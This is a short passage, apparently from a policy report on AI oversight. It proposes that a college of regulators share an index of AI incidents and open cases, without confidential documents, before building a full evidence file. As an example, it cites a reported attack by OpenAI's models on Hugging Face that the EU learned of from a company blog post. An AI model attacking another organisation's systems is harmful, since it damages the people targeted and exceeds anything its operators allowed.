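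A full evidence file would take longest, because each country would have to check and perhaps change its secrecy laws. College members could start with an index of incidents and open cases, without confidential documents. They would have to agree to add each incident as soon as they heard of it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Gao reported a complaint by Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. An index would have helped only if another authority had known sooner.
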